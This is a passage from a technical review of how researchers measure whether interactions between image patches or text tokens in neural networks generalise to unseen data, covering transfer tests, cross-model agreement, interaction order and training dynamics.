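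Each test covers one interaction on one picture, so the same two patches can pass in one photograph and fail in another. Patch positions are no longer a problem, because both networks process the same photograph. But the evidence about unseen data is now indirect. If the picture comes from the target network's training set, the reference network was not trained on it. If the reference network still has the same effect for beak and wing, it presumably learned that effect from other pictures. This reasoning assumes, as He and colleagues state, that the reference network captures the interactions inherent in the test data. As a check, they report that most interactions in an untrained target network fail the test.

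A reference network trained on the test set may learn poorly, because test sets are often much smaller than training sets. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their 2026 version by splitting the training set of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, into two equal halves and training one VGG-16 on each. But the target network then trains on only half the usual number of pictures, so it may overfit more than a normal VGG-16.

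With this set-up, 42.7% of the positive interaction effect and 31.6% of the negative effect passed, and low-order interactions passed more often than high-order ones. Taken at face value, more than half of the interaction strength in the target network did not carry over. That reading is less reliable if other factors can also make an interaction fail.

The same comparison works for any two networks that can process the same picture. Li and colleagues use it to decide whether an interaction survives pruning, the removal of some of a network's weights. They count an interaction as preserved if it is salient both before and after pruning and has the same sign.

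### Agreement between networks trained for the same task

Chen and colleagues take several networks trained for the same task, give them the same picture, and count an interaction as generalisable if it is salient in all of them. This definition does not mention unseen data. They reason that a pattern found in many networks is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one. A network's score is the share of its salient interactions that meet this definition.

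This definition measures agreement between models rather than generalisation to new data. Two networks trained on the same pictures can overfit in the same way, for instance by memorising the same mislabelled photograph, and the memorised interactions would then count as generalisable. The definition also has no condition on sign, so an interaction that raises one network's output and lowers another's can count as shared.

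Chen and colleagues also change how they extract the interactions. The usual procedure minimises the sum of absolute effects separately for each network. Theirs minimises a joint loss:

Σ over S of maxᵢ |Iᵢ(S)| + α Σ over i and S of |Iᵢ(S)|

Here Iᵢ(S) is the effect in network i, α is between 0 and 1, and the loss has such terms for both AND and OR effects. For each set, the first term counts only the largest effect among the networks, so the other networks can have effects up to that size without increasing this term.

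The joint loss removes disagreements between networks that come from arbitrary choices in the extraction. Suppose that the beak alone adds 1.0 to the output in each of two networks. AND and OR are equivalent for a single patch, so the usual procedure could record the effect as AND in one network and OR in the other. This adds 2 to the first term of the joint loss, whereas recording both effects as AND adds only 1.

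It also means that the measured agreement depends partly on the extraction method. When Chen and colleagues raised α, which weakens the relative preference for shared interactions, the proportion of shared interactions fell. For one sentence, they compared the 50 strongest interactions of two language models, BERT-base and BERT-large. The joint method found 25 in common, and the usual method found 16. Both methods were applied to the same networks and sentence, so the difference comes entirely from how they divided the outputs into AND and OR effects.

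For images, Chen and colleagues compared a ResNet-20 and a VGG-16 that distinguish the digit 3 from other digits. They found many shared interactions and suggested that a task probably has a set of "ultimate interactions" to which well-trained networks converge. The evidence for this is limited because both networks classified the digits with 100% accuracy, and the researchers chose the patches by hand on the strokes of 100 images of a 3. Two networks have fewer opportunities to learn different things on such an easy task than on photographs of 200 kinds of object.

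Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, add the condition that a shared interaction must have the same sign in both networks. They compare pairs of language models on the same text and find that more advanced models share more interactions. Shared interactions also cancel each other out less than unshared ones do, so they account for most of the output. Lou and colleagues interpret unshared interactions as noise-like patterns specific to one model, but they leave open why models agree. One possible reason is that language models often share much of their training text. If that is why they agree, their agreement is weak evidence that the shared interactions generalise to text none of them has seen.

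### Why a valid interaction can fail

An interaction may fail the transfer test because the reference network has learned a different but equally valid way to recognise the same class. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found large differences of this kind on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes. For each test image, they kept the 5% of pixels that best preserved the confidence of one ResNet-18, and set the others to zero. That network still classified 94.8% of the images correctly. Other trained networks did much worse on the same pixels, although guessing would give only 10%:

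| Network | Accuracy on the pixels chosen for the first ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| First ResNet-18 | 94.8% |
| Second ResNet-18 | 25.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 29.2% |
| VGG-16 | 27.5% |

When Carter and colleagues trained new networks on images reduced to these pixels, the networks learned to classify them well, even if a network of a different architecture had selected the pixels. A pattern can therefore help to predict the class throughout a dataset and still have little effect on another network that has already been trained. The experiment concerns pixels, not interactions, but the transfer test also compares two networks' responses to partly masked images.

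An interaction can also fail to count as generalisable because the feature it represents is rare. If only a few photographs show a species with its wings spread, and most of them are in the target network's half of the data, the reference network has little chance to learn the relevant interaction.

The extraction itself also causes some failures. Even two extractions from the same network can largely disagree if they start from different random values. Using the same starting values for the target and reference networks reduces the problem, but the networks' outputs still differ, and a small difference may move an effect from an AND interaction to an OR interaction.

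A third network, trained on the same pictures as the target network but from different random starting weights, would help to separate these causes. If interactions failed to transfer even to this network, the cause would be something other than new data, such as chance in training or extraction. Only a further drop in transfer to a network trained on different pictures would be evidence of overfitting to particular pictures.

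### Why an invalid interaction can pass

The reference network also overfits, especially to its own training pictures. This does the most harm when its peculiar interactions match those of the target network. If 79 of the 2,048 candidates are salient in the reference network, a candidate drawn at random has about a 4% chance of being among them, and about a 2% chance of also having the right sign. But salient interactions are not spread evenly over the candidates. If nearly all single-patch effects are salient in both networks, requiring salience in the reference network excludes almost none of them, and an effect with a random sign would pass half the time. A pass rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate expected by chance at the same order.

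Networks with the same architecture may also respond similarly to the masking itself. If both lose confidence when a blank block appears in the middle of a wing, the resulting effect can pass the test for generalisability without reflecting anything about birds. Most interactions from an untrained network fail the test, which suggests that architecture alone does not cause much transfer, but training could still make two networks respond similarly to blank blocks.

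A test that uses several reference networks needs a rule for how many of them must agree. He and colleagues tried passing an interaction if it transfers to at least one of k reference networks, a rule that can only become more lenient as k grows. They call it an open problem whether an interaction that transfers to one of the k networks is truly generalisable. Chen and colleagues require all the networks to agree, so adding networks can only make their rule stricter. The table compares the two rules for five networks, assuming that an interaction has the same chance of transferring to each, independently of the others.

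| Chance of transfer to each network | Transfers to at least one of five | Transfers to all five |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 59% |

An effect with a 50% chance of transfer, such as one whose sign is random, would nearly always count as generalisable under the first rule and almost never under the second. Reporting the share of reference networks to which each interaction transfers would avoid having to choose between the rules and would keep more information.

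The threshold causes a similar loss of information. With a threshold of 0.056, an effect of 0.06 fails if its counterpart in the reference network is 0.05, although the two are nearly equal. An effect of 2.0 passes if its counterpart is 0.06, and its whole strength then counts as generalisable. The Jaccard ratio for the two columns of effects in the bird example is 2.24/4.0, or 56%, compared with 83% from the transfer test. The ratio is lower because it counts only the part of each effect that the networks have in common.

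Raising the threshold also removes weak interactions from the target network, many of which would probably have failed, but it makes the remaining ones less likely to have a salient counterpart. A network that is more confident overall has larger log odds and therefore larger effects, so its interactions exceed the same fixed threshold more easily. Chen and colleagues set a separate threshold for each network, relative to its own effects.

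### Shortcuts that generalise within a benchmark

Even perfect versions of these tests would not show that a network reaches correct answers for the right reasons. All three compare the network with pictures from what is normally the same collection, or with other networks trained on it, so a misleading regularity that runs through the whole collection will pass. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that based its decisions on rulers in the photographs, which were there because dermatologists had already suspected cancer. If such photographs were divided at random into two halves, both would contain rulers, and a reference network could easily learn the same interaction between ruler and skin.

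Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. To test whether such parts really predict the class, they trained new networks only on CIFAR-10 images that were missing 95% of their pixels, and tested them on images reduced in the same way. The networks did almost as well as ones trained and tested on complete images:

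| Network | Accuracy with complete images | Accuracy with selected 5% of pixels | Accuracy with random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Four people correctly identified an average of 19.2% of 100 of the reduced images, compared with about 94% for complete images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a network trained on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for complete images. The pixels that supported a prediction were often outside the object. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a pizza they were mainly on the plate and table.

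A network may need more of an image to classify it than the results with selected pixels suggest. The network that selected the pixels had access to the whole image, so the positions of the pixels it kept could reveal its prediction to a newly trained network. Random pixels don't have this problem, because their positions contain no information about the class. Networks given random pixels still reached about 50% accuracy, five times the rate for guessing. So CIFAR-10 contains patterns that predict the class in new images from the same collection, even when a person would see little more than scattered dots.

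Zhou and colleagues accept this consequence and write that their measure of generalisation does not depend on whether an interaction fits human concepts. This is a sensible choice for explaining the gap between training and test loss. The test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, so an interaction involving a ruler lowers both losses and does not widen the gap. The interaction becomes harmful when the network is used on photographs from a clinic that never uses rulers. One could detect it by training the reference network on photographs from that clinic, since the interaction should then fail to transfer.

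## Do complex interactions generalise worse than simple ones?

Complex interactions usually generalise worse than simple ones. On several measures, interactions among many patches have consistently carried over to unseen data less well than interactions among few. It is less certain how much of the difference comes from what the networks learned and how much from the way the tests work.

### Transfer rates by order and sign

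The clearest figures date from August 2026, when Zhang and colleagues applied the transfer test to two VGG-16 networks, each trained on one half of the Tiny-ImageNet training pictures. After 256 epochs (passes through the training pictures), they computed what share of the target network's salient effect also appeared in the reference network:

| Interactions in the target network | Share of effect that transfers |
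|---|---|
| First order | over 70% |
| Sixth order | 32.75% |
| All positive | 42.7% |
| All negative | 31.6% |

These rates are shares of total strength. The overall rate for positive effects is much closer to the sixth-order rate than to the first-order rate, so most of the strength in this network probably came from orders above the first.

The gap between positive and negative effects may have little to do with learning. A positive effect passes only if its counterpart in the reference network is also positive, so positive effects pass more often by chance if that network has more positive effects than negative ones. A split of 57.5% to 42.5% would be enough to produce the observed ratio of 42.7 to 31.6. Such a split is plausible because the effects must add up to the rise in log odds from the fully masked picture to the complete one. Order may also contribute, because if positive and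 negative effects balance at high orders, as Li and colleagues found, any surplus of positive effects is at low orders, where transfer is better.

Language models show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model of similar size, and Phi-4 with a larger DeepSeek model. In both pairs, the models shared first- and second-order interactions most. Zhang and colleagues drew no strong conclusions about orders eight to ten, where the models had very few interactions to compare.

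### A sharper drop between different architectures

Li and colleagues report that generalisation declines much more steeply with order than it did between the two VGG-16 networks, where a third of the sixth-order effect transferred. They tested eight image classifiers and four language models, and found that nearly all generalisable interactions were of orders one to three. Interactions of order four and above were "almost entirely non-generalizable".

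The reference networks probably explain much of this disagreement. Li and colleagues could not retrain large models on held-out data, so they used existing models with other architectures as references. They used a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) as the reference for three ResNets and a ResNet as the reference for three vision transformers. All six were trained on ImageNet. ResNet-56 and VGG-19, both trained on CIFAR-10, were references for each other.

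In these comparisons, the reference network had usually been trained on the same pictures as the target network. Yet far fewer high-order interactions transferred than between the VGG-16 networks, which had no training pictures in common. If high-order interactions failed to transfer only because they were specific to particular training pictures, more of them should have transferred here. Many therefore seem to depend on the architecture, which is a different problem from overfitting to particular pictures.

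The two studies are not exactly comparable, because they also masked the pictures differently. Li and colleagues used smaller blocks, dividing the feature maps into 49 or 64 instead of 25. They also masked vision transformers after the first convolutional layer, but ResNets only after two stages. By that point each block of a ResNet's features contains information from a wider area of the picture, so masking the block in the same position removes different information from the two networks.

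### The earlier evidence

The claim that higher-order interactions generalise worse predates the transfer test. *Concept-Level Explanation for the Generalization of a DNN* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it after comparing the average effects of interactions in training and test samples. These effects became less similar as order rose in three image classifiers trained on handwritten digits (AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20) and in small networks trained on the two tabular datasets.

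Later papers repeated the comparison on harder images. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* reports the same decline for VGG networks on ten classes each from CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and cropped bird photographs. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) included OR interactions, compared only salient effects, and found the decline in three image classifiers and a small language model.

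#### Sign changes under adversarial perturbation

Zhou and colleagues also examined whether interactions keep their sign under adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes computed to mislead a network. For each input, they listed the salient interactions, added the perturbation, and counted how many effects changed sign. Higher-order interactions changed sign more often in AlexNet and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and in the networks for tabular data.

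This shows that high-order effects are less stable, but pictures don't typically differ in the way the perturbation changes them. A successful attack makes the log odds of the true class negative, so the effects have to change enough to lower their sum. Weak effects also change sign more easily than strong ones. If salient high-order effects tend to be weaker than low-order ones, they would change sign more often even if every effect shifted by the same amount. Comparing effects of equal strength at different orders would remove this problem.

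In a related experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, using adversarial training on perturbed images to make some classes more robust and normal training for the rest. The less robust classes had stronger high-order interactions. This again links order to sensitivity to perturbations, but it is evidence about generalisation only if robust features generalise better, as Zhou and colleagues assume.

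#### Wrong labels

Experiments with wrong labels give more direct evidence about overfitting, because a network can fit a random wrong label only by memorising something about the picture. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels wrong. They measured the average strength of interactions at each order, relative to the average change in output between complete and fully masked pictures. Networks trained with more wrong labels had stronger high-order interactions.

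These networks also seemed to learn low-order interactions more slowly. Zhou and colleagues compared the interactions after each epoch with those in the finished network. For first-order interactions, the similarity rose later when more labels were wrong. However, similarity to the finished network would also be low in the early epochs if a network learned its first-order interactions early and then altered them while memorising wrong labels.

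The averages do not show whether the additional high-order strength came from the mislabelled pictures or from all pictures. *Two-Phase Dynamics* separates the two by comparing 100 mislabelled pictures with 100 ordinary ones in the same network. Only 0.17% of the training pictures had wrong labels. The networks used interactions of much higher order for the mislabelled pictures.

Memorisation plausibly produces complex interactions. Suppose a training set contains one photograph of a sparrow labelled "gull". If the network raised the score for "gull" whenever a sparrow's beak was visible, it would make mistakes on every other sparrow. To fit the wrong label without those mistakes, it must respond to a combination of details found only in that photograph. Masking any one of many patches may remove this response, which makes it a high-order interaction. This explains why memorised patterns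 tend to be complex, but it does not show that complex patterns are mostly memorised.

#### The first direct test

He et al. objected that the similarity measure cannot be used to judge individual interactions. They applied their transfer test to VGG and ResNet image classifiers and to language models, and again found that high-order interactions generalised less often. The decline in generalisation with order therefore does not depend on the older measure. He et al. say that this decline has only empirical support and call for a more rigorous theoretical justification, although Zhou et al. had already offered a theorem.

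### Why noise could affect complex interactions more

The theorem concerns small random variations in the input. Its main idea is that a high-order interaction behaves like a product of many factors, and a product becomes less stable as the number of factors grows.

Zhou and colleagues treat each input variable as a single number xᵢ and add independent Gaussian noise εᵢ with standard deviation δ. They set each variable's baseline value at a distance α from xᵢ. If noise away from the baseline counts as positive, a visible variable is at a signed distance of α + εᵢ from its baseline, and a masked variable is at a distance of 0.

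Next they write the network's output as a Taylor series around the fully masked input. A Taylor series represents a function as a sum of terms, and here each term is a coefficient multiplied by powers of some of the distances. Only the terms that contain every variable in S, and no others, contribute to the AND interaction of S:

- A term that contains a variable outside S is zero, because the formula for I(S) uses only samples in which that variable is masked.
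- A term that lacks some variable in S has the same value whether that variable is visible or masked, so the alternating signs in the formula cancel it.

The simplest remaining term contains each of the m variables once. Dividing it by its value without noise gives

π = (1 + ε₁/α)(1 + ε₂/α) … (1 + ε_m/α)

Each factor has a mean of 1, and the factors are independent, so π also has a mean of 1 at every order. The second moment, which is the mean of the square, is different. For one factor it is

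E[(1 + ε/α)²] = 1 + 2E[ε]/α + E[ε²]/α² = 1 + δ²/α²

because the noise has a mean of zero. Multiplying the m factors gives

E[π²] = (1 + δ²/α²)^m

and the variance is this value minus 1. With noise equal to 30% of the distance to the baseline (δ/α = 0.3), the results are:

| Order m | Second moment | Variance | Standard deviation | Chance of a change of sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.04% |
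| 5 | 1.54 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 1.37 | 1.17 | 0.4% |

At order ten, the term's standard deviation is larger than its mean, so its size is very unreliable. Its sign is still reliable, because a factor becomes negative only if the noise exceeds the distance to the baseline, which is 3.3 times the noise's standard deviation. Simple product terms therefore can't explain the frequent sign changes that Zhou and colleagues observed under adversarial perturbation.

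#### The assumptions behind the theorem

The Taylor series requires a smooth function, but AlexNet, VGG and ResNet use ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The networks' outputs therefore have kinks, and a Taylor series around one point cannot reproduce the function beyond the nearest kink. At best, the theorem describes a smooth approximation of these networks.

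An image patch also contains many pixels rather than a single number, and realistic variation changes them together, for example when a bird turns its head. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their noise does not represent changes in texture or shape, and present the result as a conceptual insight.

A term's sensitivity to noise depends on the powers of its variables as well as on its order. The theorem also covers terms in which a variable is raised to a higher power. At the same noise level, the square of a single factor has a variance of about 0.38, while a simple product of three factors has a variance of about 0.30. A first-order interaction that responds sharply to one patch can therefore be less stable than a third-order interaction built from simple products.

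#### From single terms to whole interactions

A whole interaction is a weighted sum of many such terms. Zhou and colleagues argue that the terms for one set of variables are "roughly positively correlated" because they depend on the same noise. They conclude that the variance of the whole interaction also grows roughly exponentially with order.

This works if the weights have the same sign. If they don't, positively correlated terms cancel. For example, if two tenth-order terms each have a variance of 1.37 and their correlation is 0.9, their weighted sum has a variance of 5.2 and a mean of 2 when both weights are +1. Changing one weight to −1 reduces the variance to 0.27, but it also reduces the mean to 0, so noise alone determines the sign. Such cancellation could explain the sign changes, but the theorem does not show that it becomes more common at high orders. The theorem also does not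 restrict the weights, so the variance could fall as order rises if the weights shrink quickly.

Zhou and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the inputs of trained networks, computed the variance of each interaction, and averaged it over all interactions of the same order. The average variance grew roughly exponentially with order.

This agrees with their prediction, but the subtraction in the definition of an interaction could produce the same growth. If the noise changed every masked output independently, the variance of an interaction would double with each order and be 512 times as large at order ten as at order one. In the table above, it is only 15 times as large. Masked versions of one noisy input share much of their noise, so their outputs do not vary independently and doubling is an extreme case. Still, exponential growth is not specific evidence that the network multiplies patches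 together.

### Does sensitivity to noise explain poor generalisation?

High-order interactions could be more sensitive to noise without generalising worse. The theorem considers one fixed network as its input varies, whereas the transfer test compares two networks on the same picture, without added noise. An interaction could change greatly when someone alters a few pixels and still appear in both networks.

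The theorem is closer to the older similarity test, which compares one network's effects across different pictures. But in the theorem, training and test pictures vary in the same way. A simple product term averages about 1 in both groups at any order, so the similarity should approach 1 as the number of pictures grows. With 100 pictures in each group, sampling error alone would reduce it to about 0.97 at order one and 0.88 at order ten. With 10,000 pictures in each group, both values would be above 0.98. In a small sample, sampling error can therefore make similarity decline with order even when there is no overfitting.

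Overfitting requires a difference between training pictures and other pictures, which only training can create. Sensitivity might help create it, because adjusting an effect that changes greatly from one picture to the next may let the network fit one training picture without disturbing its output on others. The results for mislabelled pictures are consistent with this explanation, but the theorem cannot confirm it because it does not include training.

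### Other reasons for a decline with order

Measurement error could lower the measured transfer rate at high orders, because extracting a higher-order interaction combines more outputs, which amplifies their small irregularities. Suppose, for example, that half of the sixth-order effect in the target network came from such irregularities and had a 5% chance of passing the test. If 60% of the other half transferred, the overall rate would be 32.5%, almost exactly the measured figure. The true rate for sixth-order interactions could then be nearly twice the reported one.

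The test also requires an exact match between sets of patches, which is harder to achieve for large sets. Suppose one network responds to six patches on a bird, and the other responds to five of the same patches and a neighbouring one. The two have learned nearly the same thing, but the interaction fails the test. With ten patches available, a given set of six can be turned into 24 other sets by exchanging one patch, six by removing one and four by adding one. A measure that gave partial credit for overlapping sets would show how many high-order failures are near misses.

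Chance agreement, by contrast, favours first-order effects over sixth-order ones. As before, if every patch has a salient effect in the reference network, a first-order effect with a random sign would pass half the time. But ten patches form 210 sets of six, which makes 420 possible sixth-order effects, counting both AND and OR. If only 21 of these are salient, a sixth-order effect with a random sign would pass 2.5% of the time. The measured rates would then be 1.4 times the chance rate at order one and 13 times at order six.

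Chance agreement at order one could be higher still, because the signs are probably not random. If 80% of first-order effects were positive in each network, their signs would agree 68% of the time even if the networks shared only a general tendency for visible patches to help. A first-order rate just over 70% would then be barely above chance. Low-order effects would still carry over better in absolute terms, which is what matters for the network's output on new pictures. But the sixth-order rate would be stronger evidence that the two networks had learned the same specific pattern.

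### Which controls the papers run

The experiments control for some of these problems. The untrained network that He and colleagues tested has mostly middle-order interactions, and most of them fail to transfer, so chance is unlikely to explain the sixth-order rate. But an untrained network has few low-order interactions, so this control provides little evidence about chance agreement at order one.

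Using several reference networks matters most at middle orders, where there are many more possible sets of input variables and a single network is more likely to have missed a generalisable one. But because the pass rule is lenient, using several networks also creates more opportunities for agreement by chance.

To limit measurement error, Li and colleagues let the extraction correct each output by up to 2% of the difference between the outputs for the complete and the fully masked picture. They also extract interactions from both networks jointly, as Chen and colleagues proposed, but with a loss that accounts for signs. Part of this loss is 1 if both networks have an effect of 1 for the same set, and 2 if one effect is 1 and the other is −1. The loss favours agreement wherever the outputs permit it, so an arbitrary division between AND and OR effects is less likely to explain the low transfer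 rates above order three. Zhang and colleagues also use joint extraction for their VGG-16 networks, and this may raise the transfer rates they report at every order.

None of these controls separates the effect of new pictures from the effect of training a second network. Researchers could separate them by reporting, for each order, the transfer rate to the additional network suggested earlier, which differs from the target network only in its random starting weights. If 35% of the sixth-order effect transferred to that network, nearly all of the failures at that order would come from differences between training runs or from the extraction. If 80% transferred, most of the drop to 32.75% would come from the pictures.

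### Order as a predictor

Order helps predict whether an interaction will transfer, but it can't replace the test. Classifying every first-order interaction in the VGG-16 experiment as generalisable and every sixth-order interaction as non-generalisable would be wrong for up to 30% of the first-order effect and about a third of the sixth-order effect. Some complex interactions may be necessary, for instance to distinguish two bird species that share each marking and differ only in the combination.

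Any cut-off also depends on the size of the patches. Li and colleagues treat orders one to three as low because transfer nearly disappeared above order three. Six blocks cover about 12% of a feature map divided into 49 blocks, but 24% of one divided into 25, as in the VGG-16 experiment. An order-six interaction in one study may therefore involve half as much of the picture as one in another study.

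## How do a network's interactions change during training?

Overfitting develops during training, so researchers have also extracted interactions from networks saved after successive epochs. They found that interaction strength first shifts towards low orders and later spreads to higher ones. The second shift begins at about the time the gap between training and test loss opens.

### Interactions before training

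In a network with random weights, the interactions are noise. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* derives how their total strength depends on order. Suppose that every interaction follows the same normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. Its average absolute value is then s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. Since n variables form (n choose m) sets of size m, the expected total strength of the AND interactions at order m is

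(n choose m) × s√(2/π)

For ten variables, the total interaction strengths at orders one to ten are proportional to 10, 45, 120, 210, 252, 210, 120, 45, 10 and 1. OR interactions double every total without changing the proportions. The distribution is spindle-shaped, with total strength peaking at middle orders and small at both ends. It peaks there only because middle orders have more interactions. A fifth-order interaction is no stronger on average than a first-order one, but there are about 25 times as many.

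The derivation depends on the assumption that the variance is equal at every order. Noise in the network's outputs would not generally have this effect. If the outputs for the 1,024 masked samples contained independent errors of equal size, the standard deviation of an interaction would grow as 2^(m/2), as it does in extraction. Total strength would then be proportional to (n choose m) × 2^(m/2), which peaks at order six:

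| Order | Number of sets | Share of strength, equal variance | Share of strength, independent output noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 45 | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 120 | 11.7% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 210 | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 252 | 24.6% | 21.2% |
| 6 | 210 | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| 7 | 120 | 11.7% | 20.2% |
| 8 | 45 | 4.4% | 10.7% |
| 9 | 10 | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Orders above five hold 38% of the strength in one case and 60% in the other. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Even in an untrained network, two masked samples that differ in one patch usually produce similar outputs, and the subtraction cancels much of what they share. Strength should therefore grow more slowly with order than it would with independent noise. Both assumptions lead to a spindle, so the spindles measured in untrained networks do not show which is closer to the truth. The position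 of the peak would be more informative, but it also depends on the tolerance and threshold used in the extraction.

### The two phases

*Two-Phase Dynamics* tracked interactions in image classifiers ranging from the small LeNet to VGG-16, two BERT language models and a point-cloud network, each trained for 512 epochs. All of them went through the same two phases. In the first, middle- and high-order interactions weakened and low-order ones grew, until most networks had almost only the lowest-order interactions. In the second, the networks gained interactions of gradually increasing order, and some ended up with many middle- and high-order ones.

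Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, found the same two phases in similar networks. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found them again in a VGG-16 trained on Tiny-ImageNet for 256 epochs. Both groups extracted the interactions from pictures outside the training set, using 50 test samples for each network in the 2024 study and one validation picture from each of 200 classes in the 2026 study. The complex interactions of the second phase are therefore more than memorised descriptions of those pictures. A network that fits details of its training pictures apparently also responds to complicated combinations of patches in new ones.

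The interactions that the first phase is said to "remove" may have weakened only in relative terms. A network's outputs grow greatly during training, so Ren and colleagues divide the strength at each order by the average over all orders. If low-order strength grows from 10 to 450 while middle-order strength stays at 50, the middle orders fall from 83% of the total to 10%, although nothing has disappeared. The threshold for salience, 3% of the average change in output between masked and complete inputs, also rises as the outputs grow, so an early interaction can fall below it without becoming weaker. *Two-Phase Dynamics* defines strength without dividing by the average, so its declining curves are better evidence of an absolute decline, but it too counts only salient effects.

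The phases align with the loss gap partly by definition, because *Two-Phase Dynamics* ends the first phase at the epoch when the gap begins to grow. But the measurements also show that most networks had almost only low-order interactions just before that epoch and acquired higher-order ones after it. A stricter test would locate the boundary from the interactions alone, for instance at the epoch with the lowest average order, and then compare it with the epoch when the gap begins to grow.

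Ren and colleagues also gave random labels to 1% of the training pictures in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 5% of the bird photographs to make overfitting more pronounced. Some of the late rise in order in those runs probably comes from memorising wrong labels. But the two phases also appeared on Tiny-ImageNet and on the text and point-cloud datasets, where the researchers added no wrong labels.

### From two phases to three

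Test accuracy usually keeps improving in the second phase, even as the loss gap grows. The network is still learning useful interactions along with those that do not carry over. To separate the two, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN*, tracked the share of salient interaction strength that transfers to a reference network. They distinguish three phases:

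| Phase | What the network learns | Transfer to the reference network | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly low-order interactions, while the initial noise disappears | The share that transfers rises | Training and test loss fall |
| 2 | Low-order interactions and increasingly complex ones | New interactions transfer less and less | Test loss falls more slowly than training loss |
| 3 | Almost only high-order interactions | New interactions mostly fail | Training loss falls, test loss stays level or rises |

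Both accounts have the same first phase. He and colleagues divide the second phase of the older account into a second and a third, according to whether the network is still learning much that transfers.

An invented example shows why the share alone cannot locate that boundary. Suppose a network ends the first phase with a total strength of 10, of which 7 transfers. The second phase adds 10 more, of which 5 transfers, and the third adds another 10, of which 1 transfers. The share that transfers falls in both later phases, from 70% to 60% and then to 43%. The amount that transfers grows from 7 to 12 in the second phase but only from 12 to 13 in the third. This amount therefore distinguishes learning that still helps on new pictures from learning that hardly does. Because the change is gradual, the exact boundary is partly a choice.

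Zhang and colleagues compare an early and a late stage of training. After 8 epochs, the strength in their VGG-16 was mainly in first- and second-order interactions, which already transferred well, and higher orders were much weaker. By epoch 256 the network had gained substantial strength at higher orders, where less of it transferred. This fits both accounts, but it comes from a different run from the one in which they followed the two phases. They trained on half of the Tiny-ImageNet training pictures for the transfer test and on all of them for the two phases. With the same batch size, an epoch on half the pictures has half as many weight updates, so epoch 8 in the transfer run corresponds to roughly epoch 4 in the two-phase run.

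He and colleagues say that the reason for the three phases remains unproven. There is, however, a theory of why order rises.

### A theory of falling noise

Ren and colleagues explain the rise in order by noise that diminishes as training proceeds. They begin with the matching identity, which expresses the output for a masked sample x_S as a weighted sum:

v(x_S) = Σ over T of w_T J_T(x_S)

Here w_T is the AND interaction of the set T, and J_T(x_S) is 1 if every variable in T is visible and 0 otherwise. The empty set is included, and its weight is the output for the fully masked picture. The same argument applies to OR interactions, with the masked and visible states swapped.

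They then treat training as a regression towards the finished network. Let w*_T be the interactions of the finished network and y_S its output for x_S. Training means finding the weights w_T that minimise the average of (y_S − Σ w_T J_T(x_S))² over all masked samples. The solution is w*, so this problem describes only the end of training.

Noise supplies the earlier stages. The parameters of an untrained network are random, and Ren and colleagues assume that training gradually reduces this randomness. They represent it by adding an error ε_T to each J_T, with a mean of zero and a variance of 2^|T| σ². The factor 2^|T| is the growth of errors with order that also affects extraction. They assume that the errors are independent of one another. Averaging over the errors then turns the regression into the problem of minimising

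mean over S of (y_S − Σ w_T J_T(x_S))² + σ² Σ over T of 2^|T| w_T²

The first part rewards agreement with the finished network. The second part penalises large weights, as in ridge regression, and this penalty doubles with each order.

The simplest case has one interaction of order m, whose variables are all visible. Minimising (w* − w)² + 2^m σ² w² gives

w = w* / (1 + 2^m σ²)

The table shows what fraction of its final effect such an interaction has at different levels of noise:

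| Noise σ² | Order 1 | Order 5 | Order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 24% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 76% | 9% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 97% | 49% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As the noise falls, the first-order interaction approaches its final value long before the tenth-order one does, which accounts for the rising order of interactions in the second phase.

With many overlapping interactions, one has to solve for all the weights together. Let J be the table of zeros and ones with a row for each masked sample and a column for each interaction, and let D be the diagonal matrix with the entries 2^|T|. The solution is

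ŵ = M w*, where M = (JᵀJ + 2ⁿ σ² D)⁻¹ JᵀJ

The matrix M turns the final interactions into those of an earlier stage. It depends only on the number of variables and the noise, because J is the same for every network and every picture. Without noise, M leaves the final interactions unchanged. With noise, it shrinks high orders more than low ones, and it also mixes them. Suppose that the finished network has an AND interaction of 1 between two patches and no other effects. Solving the equations gives:

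| Noise σ² | Effect of each patch alone | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

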